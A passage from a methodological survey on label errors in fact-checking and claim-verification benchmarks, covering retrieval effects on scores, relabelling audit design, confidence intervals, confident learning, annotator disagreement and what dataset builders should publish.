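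Usmanova and colleagues attribute the fall on ClimateCheck to poor search results that misled the models, but part of it may come from models that read the evidence correctly. The gold labels are based on the abstracts the annotators saw, and the search often returned different ones. If a returned abstract doesn't settle the claim, "not enough information" is the right answer for that abstract, but the scorer marks it wrong. Consistent with this, they report that overuse of this label was the language models' main error on datasets of this kind.

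The 14 to 22 points measure the gap between good evidence and bad, which isn't the same as the value of having evidence. The test with Claude Opus 4.8 makes the difference clear:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, scores were 49 points higher with gold evidence than with retrieved evidence, but only 6 points (four claims) higher than with no evidence. On ClimateCheck, the gain over no evidence was one claim.

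AVeriTeC's gold evidence may also make the task too easy. It consists of answers written or copied by annotators, and Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* that these answers can state the fact-checker's conclusion. They checked 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and a harder version of FEVER, first against small collections of annotated evidence and then against full collections, where accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower. Only 39 of the 99 AVeriTeC claims had all their cited pages in the archive, so the search could not have found every cited page for the rest.

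In the small collections, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were supported or refuted, even though it had the complete annotated evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave that answer in 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave a firm verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch poorly justified verdicts overrode it.

### Are gaps below five points meaningful?

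Usmanova and colleagues advise against relying on accuracy differences of less than about five points, because wrong labels could explain them. They base this partly on a sample of 40 errors by the systems they tested. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each was a real error, an annotation mistake or debatable. The models agreed on 72% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.55, and both put 38% in the last two categories.

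According to another part of the appendix, annotation issues account for most failures on all four datasets. The 38% figure doesn't support this, and an average of ten errors per dataset is too few to establish it for each one. For a random sample of 40, the 95% interval around 38% runs from about 24% to 53%. Both judges also come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes, and no person checked their decisions.

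The sample doesn't show which way the labels err. The paper prints four of the doubtful cases, and their gold labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence". In the "supported" case, the claim is that a protein regulates inflammation, while the abstract uses "modulates". The sample contained only the tested system's errors, so it could not include a claim wrongly labeled "supported" that the system also labeled "supported".

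The five-point threshold is a rule of thumb. With two labels, the formula for one verifier's score gives the effect of wrong labels on the gap between two verifiers, A and B:

$$\text{measured gap} - \text{true gap} = \frac{2(k_A - k_B)}{n}$$

Verifiers A and B repeat $k_A$ and $k_B$ wrong labels, and $n$ is the number of claims. On 1,000 claims, A gains five undeserved points over B if it repeats 25 more wrong labels. Even if 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured gap is accurate when both verifiers repeat equally many of them. If A repeats all 100 and B repeats none, the gap is off by 20 points. The size of a gap therefore doesn't show whether it is real, since wrong labels could account for all of a ten-point gap and a three-point gap can be real.

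There are other reasons to be cautious about small gaps. On a random sample of 300 claims, a verifier that is right half the time has a margin of error of almost six points either way. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 identical requests, 20 verdicts changed, and they decided not to draw conclusions from a gap of four points or less alone. The five-point rule is a useful warning, but a larger gap doesn't prove that one verifier is better.

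### What these tests miss

A dataset can pass both the claim-only and evidence-only tests and still contain a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by hiding one code word in each of the two texts. Neither word reveals the label, but the combination does, so a model that sees both texts can score 100% without understanding either. Word overlap between a claim and a passage works similarly, because measuring it requires both texts.

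None of these tests identifies a wrong label. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved from the small collections to all of Wikipedia, the drop in FEVER accuracy came from claims labelled "not enough information". Related but inconclusive text may have misled the model, or the larger collection may have contained evidence that FEVER's annotators had missed, and the scores look the same either way.

False support labels can also go undetected by every test in the table. This can happen when annotators consistently accept partial support and a verifier learns to do the same. For the claim that the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction, both accept a passage that gives only the opening year. If the wording contains no cues, the verifier can't predict the label from the claim alone or the passage alone. Swapping in a passage about another bridge changes its answer to "not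 enough information", and changing 1932 to 1934 in the original passage changes it to "refuted". The verifier passes every test, although nobody has checked the construction time.

Changing the construction time in the claim from four years to six would expose the problem, because the verifier would still return "supported". To find such cases, testers would have to change each part of a claim separately. The unchanged result shows only that the verifier did not use the construction time, so someone has to read the passage to check whether the gold label is also wrong.

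## Relabelling audits and the difference between error and disagreement

Checking a gold label requires rereading the passage, which is impractical for every item in a large dataset. Auditors therefore relabel a sample and use it to estimate how many labels are wrong. An audit's design limits which errors it can find. FActScore, for example, rechecked only facts labelled "not supported", so it could not find facts wrongly labelled "supported".

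### An audit protocol

The steps below combine precautions suggested by the strengths and faults of earlier audits.

1. Draw a separate random sample from each label, for example 300 "supported" items and 300 "not supported" ones. Mix them before anyone starts judging.
2. Hide the original label, the earlier votes, and any verdict or explanation from a model.
3. Show the passage as the original labeller saw it and record a judgement. Then show the full page and record another.
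4. List the parts of the claim. Mark each one as established or not, and copy out the words that establish it, along with any background fact the reader has to add.
5. Have two people judge every item independently. Where they differ, an adjudicator reads both sets of reasons, still without seeing the original label, and either picks a label or marks the item as ambiguous.
6. Compare the results with the original labels, and report false support and missed support separately.

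For the claim that the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction, a judge who saw only the passage about the opening would fill in the form like this:

| Part of the claim | Established? | Words that establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Yes | "opened to traffic in 1932" |
| Construction took four years | No | None |

One "no" rules out "supported". A lenient judge could still write "yes" in the second row, but would have to leave the last column empty or copy words that don't fit, so anyone reading the form later could see the mistake.

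Auditors can tell where an error came from by judging the snippet and the page separately. If the snippet seems to support the claim but the page doesn't, the search engine probably cut off words such as "It is a myth that". If the page supports the claim but the snippet doesn't, an audit based only on the page would count a "supported" label as correct, even though a verifier given only the snippet couldn't justify it.

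### How precise the estimate is

Suppose the judges decide that 30 of the 300 sampled "supported" labels are wrong. The estimated rate of false support is 10%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate, where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

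If judges find errors in 10% of the labels they check, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.1% to 13.9% for a sample of 300 labels and from 4.3% to 21.4% for a sample of 50. Even if they found no errors among 50 labels, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The interval accounts only for random variation in which labels were sampled, not for the judges' mistakes.

Suppose the judges also find 15 wrong labels among the 300 "not supported" items, or 5%, and that the full dataset has 7,000 "supported" labels and 3,000 "not supported" ones. The estimate is then 700 false support labels and 150 missed support labels, for an overall error rate of 8.5%. Dividing the 45 errors by the 600 items checked would give 7.5%, which is too low because "supported" items make up half the sample but 70% of the dataset.

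In this example, the passages support 6,300 + 150 = 6,450 claims and fail to support 700 + 2,850 = 3,550. Of the unsupported claims, 700/3,550, or about 20%, were wrongly labelled "supported". Of the supported claims, 150/6,450, or about 2%, were not labelled "supported" but should have been. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses these two rates, not the 10% of "supported" labels that were wrong.

### Seo and colleagues' audit of 14 datasets

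The annotators in the audit by Seo and colleagues took about four minutes per item. At that pace, two judges checking the same 600 items would need 80 hours between them, before any adjudication. Seo and colleagues therefore used language models to choose which items people should read.

Seo and colleagues started with 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, each pairing a statement with a document. An item was labelled "attributable" if the document supported the statement and "not attributable" if it did not. Before the audit, a language model had removed about 42% of the candidate statements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so they warn against applying their error rates to the original datasets.

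Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Llama 3.1) gave a verdict and a rationale for every item. On 40% of the items, at least one verdict differed from the label. GPT-4o-mini then assessed the dissenting rationales, using separate prompts to judge whether the original model had checked every important part of the statement, whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and whether each step was sound. People read only the 344 items with a rationale that passed all three checks.

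Two of the researchers read each of these items with the model's rationale. They judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong.

| Outcome | Items | Share of the 344 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Error by the model | 68 | 20% |

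The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, and a further round of checks followed to remove slips. The rationales for all 68 model errors had passed all three prompts, so passing them does not rule out a model error. In 47% of these errors, the verifier had overlooked a detail of the statement, which the completeness prompt was meant to catch.

Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items and combined them with the unflagged items and the model errors in a dataset called ClearFacts. They put the 159 ambiguous items in a second dataset, GrayFacts. MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, fell from second to fifth of nine after the clean-up, even though its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 improved more, from 72.7 to 85.4, and overtook it.

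On GrayFacts, scored against the original labels, MiniCheck came first with 30.9, while o1 scored 9.4 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. How they chose the items probably matters at least as much, because an item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had rejected its label, so other strong models were likely to reject it too.

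The readers also saw an argument against the original label before deciding whether it was wrong, and that argument had already passed three checks. The TREC judges' labels moved closer to GPT-4o's when the judges could see GPT-4o's labels, and the argument may have swayed these readers in a similar way. The question about debatable points let readers say a case was debatable instead of calling the label wrong, and they often did.

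### Which way the corrections ran

Seo and colleagues don't report how many corrections went in each direction, but their counts for each dataset give a good idea. The totals here are sums of those counts, and they differ slightly from the printed totals. After the audit, the number of "attributable" items rose from 876 to 898, while the number of "not attributable" items fell from 873 to 693.

Let x be the number of labels corrected to "attributable", y the number corrected to "not attributable", and a the number of ambiguous items that had been "attributable" before their removal. Then

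$$876 + x - y - a = 898, \quad \text{so} \quad x - y = 22 + a$$

Since x + y = 117 and a can't be negative, x is at least 70. Results from the model o1 also give a rough upper limit. It labelled 136 of the 159 ambiguous items "attributable" and had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 against the original labels. This is possible only if fewer than 40 of those items were originally labelled "attributable", so x is at most about 89. Between 60% and 76% of the corrections were therefore cases where the original label had missed support.

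The direction of the corrections varied between datasets. Among CNN news summaries, "attributable" items rose from 47 to 62 and "not attributable" ones fell from 47 to 21. In SciFact, "attributable" items fell from 45 to 42 and "not attributable" ones rose from 45 to 47, with one item removed as ambiguous, so slightly more corrections changed "attributable" to "not attributable" than the reverse.

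At least 120 of the 159 ambiguous items had the label "not attributable", and all four flagging models labelled more than 80% of the ambiguous items "attributable". Most flags therefore came from models labelling items "attributable" when annotators had not. An audit built on such lenient models is good at finding missed support but poor at finding false support, so its results don't show that missed support is the more common error in these datasets.

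### What flagging cannot find

Nobody read the other 1,405 items. Suppose the annotators labelled a claim "supported" based on the passage that gives only the Lindmark Bridge's opening year, and all four models predicted the same label. The item would stay in ClearFacts as "supported" because no prediction differed from the label. The audit cannot find false "supported" labels that every model also predicts, and these shared errors inflate a verifier's score. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain and say preliminary experiments suggested there were few, but they give no figure.

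The count of 117 errors is a minimum because the unflagged items were not read. Reading a random sample of them would allow an estimate of the total. If judges checked 300 of the 1,405 unflagged items and found 6 wrong labels, they would estimate 28 more errors, with an interval of roughly 13 to 60, which would raise the total to about 145. Reading the sample would take less work than the original reading did.

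Confident learning, an older way of choosing labels to check, has a related weakness. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, train a model on part of a dataset and have it predict label probabilities for the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction. For each label j, they then average the probability that the model gives j across the items already carrying that label:

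$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

Here X_j is the set of items with the label j. An item is suspicious if the model's probability for a different label is at least that label's average and its probability for the item's own label is below that label's average. Suppose the averages are 0.9 for "supported" and 0.6 for "not supported". An item labelled "supported" is suspicious if the model gives "not supported" a probability of 0.65. An item labelled "not supported" isn't suspicious if the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.8, because the model is usually more confident than that when it predicts support.

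The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the item's true label. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of leopards, which people are more likely to mislabel as jaguars than as bathtubs. This assumption is doubtful for support labels, because an annotator is much more likely to accept a passage that gives the right year than one about something else, though neither supports the claim. If annotators regularly accept partial support, the model learns to predict "supported" for it with high confidence, and the method treats the wrong labels as correct.

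*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Crowd workers checked the flagged items, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, and found that 51% were mislabelled on average. These checks put the error rate in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, at about 6%.

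Experts then examined 934 flagged images and 1,000 that the method had not flagged. They spent about 67 seconds on each, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6% to about 20%.

Flagging was still useful, because a flagged label was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But most of the additional "errors" weren't clear mistakes. Of the 16 percentage points, 9.1 were images where both the given label and an alternative applied, 3.7 were images where neither applied, and only 3.2 were images where just the alternative applied. The number of errors among the unflagged images therefore depends on whether a defensible label counts as wrong when another label also applies.

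### Planting items with known answers

Another way to test a labeller is to include items whose answers the auditor already knows. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Peerify* while building a system that checks whether a scientific paper supports its reviewers' claims about it. They extracted 500 claims from the papers themselves, so the right answer should always be "supported".

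Given the whole paper, OpenAI's o4-mini labelled 86.6% of these claims correctly. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues inspected 150 mistakes, 30 from each of five models, from the version of the test that gave verifiers only retrieved passages. In 83 cases, the verifier had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage did not restate a fine detail, such as an exact count, word for word. In 54, the search had missed the right passage, so the verifier's answer was correct for the text it received. The other 13 answers were unreadable.

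Planted items like these reveal only missed support, so a labeller that answered "supported" every time would score 100%. To find false support, an auditor also has to plant claims that the passage only partly supports, such as the Lindmark claim paired with a passage that gives just the opening year.

Two people labelled 300 claims from real reviews by hand. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared these labels with labels that came mostly from two language models, with a person settling the models' disagreements. The two sets of labels matched on 90.3% of the claims. The errors in the table are calculated from the published counts, with partial support treated as unsupported.

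| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Supported" labels that were wrong | 4 of 69 | 5.8% |
| Other labels that should have been "supported" | 12 of 231 | 5.2% |
| Supported claims that the labels missed | 12 of 77 | 15.6% |
| Unsupported claims labelled "supported" | 4 of 223 | 1.8% |

Missed support was three times as common as false support, but a "supported" label was about as likely to be wrong as any other label. All four rates are calculated from the same 16 errors. The sample had only 69 "supported" labels, so the interval around 5.8% runs from about 2% to 14%, and the comparison with other labels is imprecise. Seo and colleagues and the earlier audit of VeriScore also found more missed support than false support. However, how far to trust a "supported" label depends on the first row of the table, not on the total number of errors in each direction.

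### When careful readers disagree

An auditor who disagrees with a label has not necessarily found an error. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built around this problem, containing 51,369 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia passage. The claims come from yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine. Two annotators judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral, and if either chose "supports" or "refutes", at least three more people judged it. Annotators could also mark a judgement as uncertain, or mark a neutral passage as relevant to the claim.

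Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.553 for pairs with at least five judgements and no such mark, and 0.206 where at least one annotator had used a mark. Annotators often seem to know when another reading is possible, so an audit form should let them say so.

Some of the disagreements come from missing detail in the claim. For "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", the passage says that keeping one is legal in Britain without a licence. Five annotators chose "refutes", one "supports" and one "neutral". Naming a country in the claim would resolve most of this disagreement. AVeriTeC's annotators made a similar change when they added Nigeria to a claim about unemployment.

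Other disagreements are about how strongly a passage must support a claim. For the claim that having six wisdom teeth is rare, the passage says that most adults have four but some have fewer or more. Three annotators accepted this as support and two did not. The passage makes the claim likely without stating it, so the right label depends on how much support the guidelines require.

To see how much such features matter, one of the researchers classified 384 items by the kind of inference they required. The kind of inference, the length of the texts, and the presence of negations or words like "all" together explained about 37% of the variation in agreement. Vague wording had the largest effect. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the text, but ordinary mistakes could still explain much of the rest.

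Glockner and colleagues treat every judgement as a valid perspective, so they keep careless ones too. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate careless judgements from valid ones. Four annotators labelled 500 items for natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who wrote it.

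Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if every annotator who had chosen it later rejected their own explanation for it. In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators judged that the second sentence neither followed from nor contradicted the first. One chose "follows" and another "contradicts", but both later rejected their own reasoning because a low price doesn't determine the highest one.

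Such errors turned up in 188 of the 500 items. Removing them cut the number of different labels from 878 to 749, or an average of 1.5 per item. Much of the disagreement was therefore error, though a good deal remained after people reconsidered. The rate of 188 in 500 can't be applied to other datasets, because the items came from a collection chosen for its disagreements.

The method does not correct an annotator who believes that partial support is enough, because they will approve the same explanation a month later. But the explanation does expose the problem, since "the passage gives the opening year" leaves out the construction time.

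Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these distinctions into a formula. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, the error in a label has three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

β stands for the item's difficulty, ρ for the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ for factors specific to the day, such as tiredness. In their illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures, which reflects a lasting tendency. The same annotator makes a slip on "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth", labelling it correctly once and wrongly the next time.

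To tell a slip from a tendency, an auditor needs the same person to judge the same item more than once. The auditor can do this with little extra work by giving each judge a few dozen of their own items again some weeks later. Repeat judgements can't reveal a leniency that all the judges share.

### One label or all the votes

Evaluations usually score verifiers against one corrected label per item. This suits support labels better than judgements of whether a comment is offensive. A dataset can define in advance what counts as sufficient support, and many disputes end once someone writes down which part of the claim lacks evidence. VariErr NLI also shows that many minority votes are mistakes that the annotators themselves would withdraw, so keeping every vote would preserve those mistakes as if they were opinions.

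The case for keeping individual votes is strongest for ambiguous items. In AmbiFC, a single combined label would match only 66.9% of the individual judgements on the uncertain pairs, compared with 93.4% on the others. GrayFacts shows that when a dataset forces one label on such items, the scores reflect whichever convention the dataset followed and how the items were selected, and a small model can beat a much stronger one. Deleting the ambiguous items avoids this but makes the test easier than real fact-checking, where unclear claims are common.

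A scorer can use the votes directly. One of the measures in AmbiFC compares the verifier's probabilities ŷ with the shares of the votes y across the labels k:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat y_k - y_k|$$

On the wisdom-teeth claim, the votes were 60% "supports" and 40% "neutral". A verifier that gave those probabilities would score 1, one that was certain of "supports" would score 0.6, and one that was certain of "neutral" would score 0.4. If the majority vote were the only label, the two certain verifiers would score 1 and 0, which exaggerates the difference between two defensible answers.

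Annotators' votes record how people judged a passage, and most of them can misjudge the evidence. If four out of five annotators accept the passage that gives only the Lindmark Bridge's opening year, a verifier that correctly rejects it scores 0.2. It would score zero against a majority label, but the lenient answer still scores higher. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or a separate one for each annotator, but the test would not distinguish a shared truth from a shared mistake.

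It is probably best to correct a support label when an adjudicator can point to the part of the claim that the evidence does or doesn't establish, and to keep all the votes whether or not the label changes. Items that remain unresolved can stay in the dataset, marked as such, and developers can report their scores on them separately.

### What further passes settle

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested whether adding more judges resolves doubtful labels. Annotators marked whether each short section of chatbots' answers to medical questions contained a factual error. They judged truth rather than support from a given passage, so the results apply to support labels only by analogy.

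The first annotators disagreed on 402 of the 1,741 sections that contained claims. GPT-5 flagged errors in another 389 that people had passed. These sections and a few additions, 834 in all, went to medical experts and, separately, to fact-checkers who looked for published evidence. Cecil and Freedman recruited both groups through the online platform Prolific and relied on its certification of their skills.

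A single first annotator caught only 21% of the errors when measured against labels that included the medical experts' decisions, and 20% when measured against the fact-checkers' version. When the annotators were wrong, they had usually accepted something they should have rejected, which is equivalent to false support. In this respect the study differs from the audits by Seo and colleagues and by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues. One likely reason is that an error is easy to miss in a long, mostly accurate answer.

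The choice of reference labels also greatly changed how good GPT-5 appeared to be. When Cecil and Freedman used only sections on which all the first annotators agreed, 2% of the errors that GPT-5 reported counted as real. After either kind of adjudication, 90% did. The 90% figure is somewhat generous, because GPT-5's flags helped decide what the adjudicators saw, and the adjudicators read its comments before giving their final judgement. Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed the adjudicators.

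Extra passes settled individual cases much less successfully. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81%, while two fact-checkers judged 203 and agreed on 67%. Most of this agreement could be due to chance. The experts called most sections wrong, so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. For the fact-checkers, the published counts give an alpha of about 0.15. An adjudicator's decision on a single section is therefore closer to another informed opinion than to a final answer.

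The low alphas come from a pool of disputed sections, where agreement is bound to be harder to reach. Cecil and Freedman did not have anyone adjudicate a random sample, so they can't say how well experts agree on ordinary sections or how many errors remain in the 907 that never entered the pool. ClearFacts has the same limitation, although in Cecil and Freedman's study human annotators as well as a model flagged the sections.

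Cecil and Freedman also tried the method on MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers. Where GPT-5 reported an error that the original annotators had not, medical experts confirmed it 78% of the time. But these experts defined error more broadly than MedExpert's builders did, and some of the confirmed errors were minor or hardly medical. Cecil and Freedman therefore say the result is not an audit of MedExpert by its own standard. An auditor who applies a different definition from the original annotators should report how many of the changes come from the definition and how many from misreading.

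### What a dataset should publish

An outsider can audit a dataset only if its builders release more than claims, links and final labels. Five things matter most:

- The passages exactly as the labellers saw them, together with a saved copy of each full page. Pages change and search engines rewrite their snippets, so a link may no longer lead to the text that someone judged.
- The date of each search. A snippet naming PayPal's chief executive could be correct in February 2026 and wrong in March, and without the date an auditor can't tell an old fact from a bad label.
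- Every individual vote, with a code for each annotator and any written reasons. Anyone could then count how many of JSFactCheckBench's "supported" labels depend on one person, or check whether a few lenient annotators produced most of the doubtful ones.
- The rule that turned votes into labels, including what happened to ties and to votes of "not enough information". The same three votes can give "supported" under one rule and "not enough information" under another.
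- The audit sample itself, with the new judgements, the instructions, the way the builders drew the sample and the number of errors in each direction. Another team can then judge the same items again and find out whether the auditors were too lenient or too strict.
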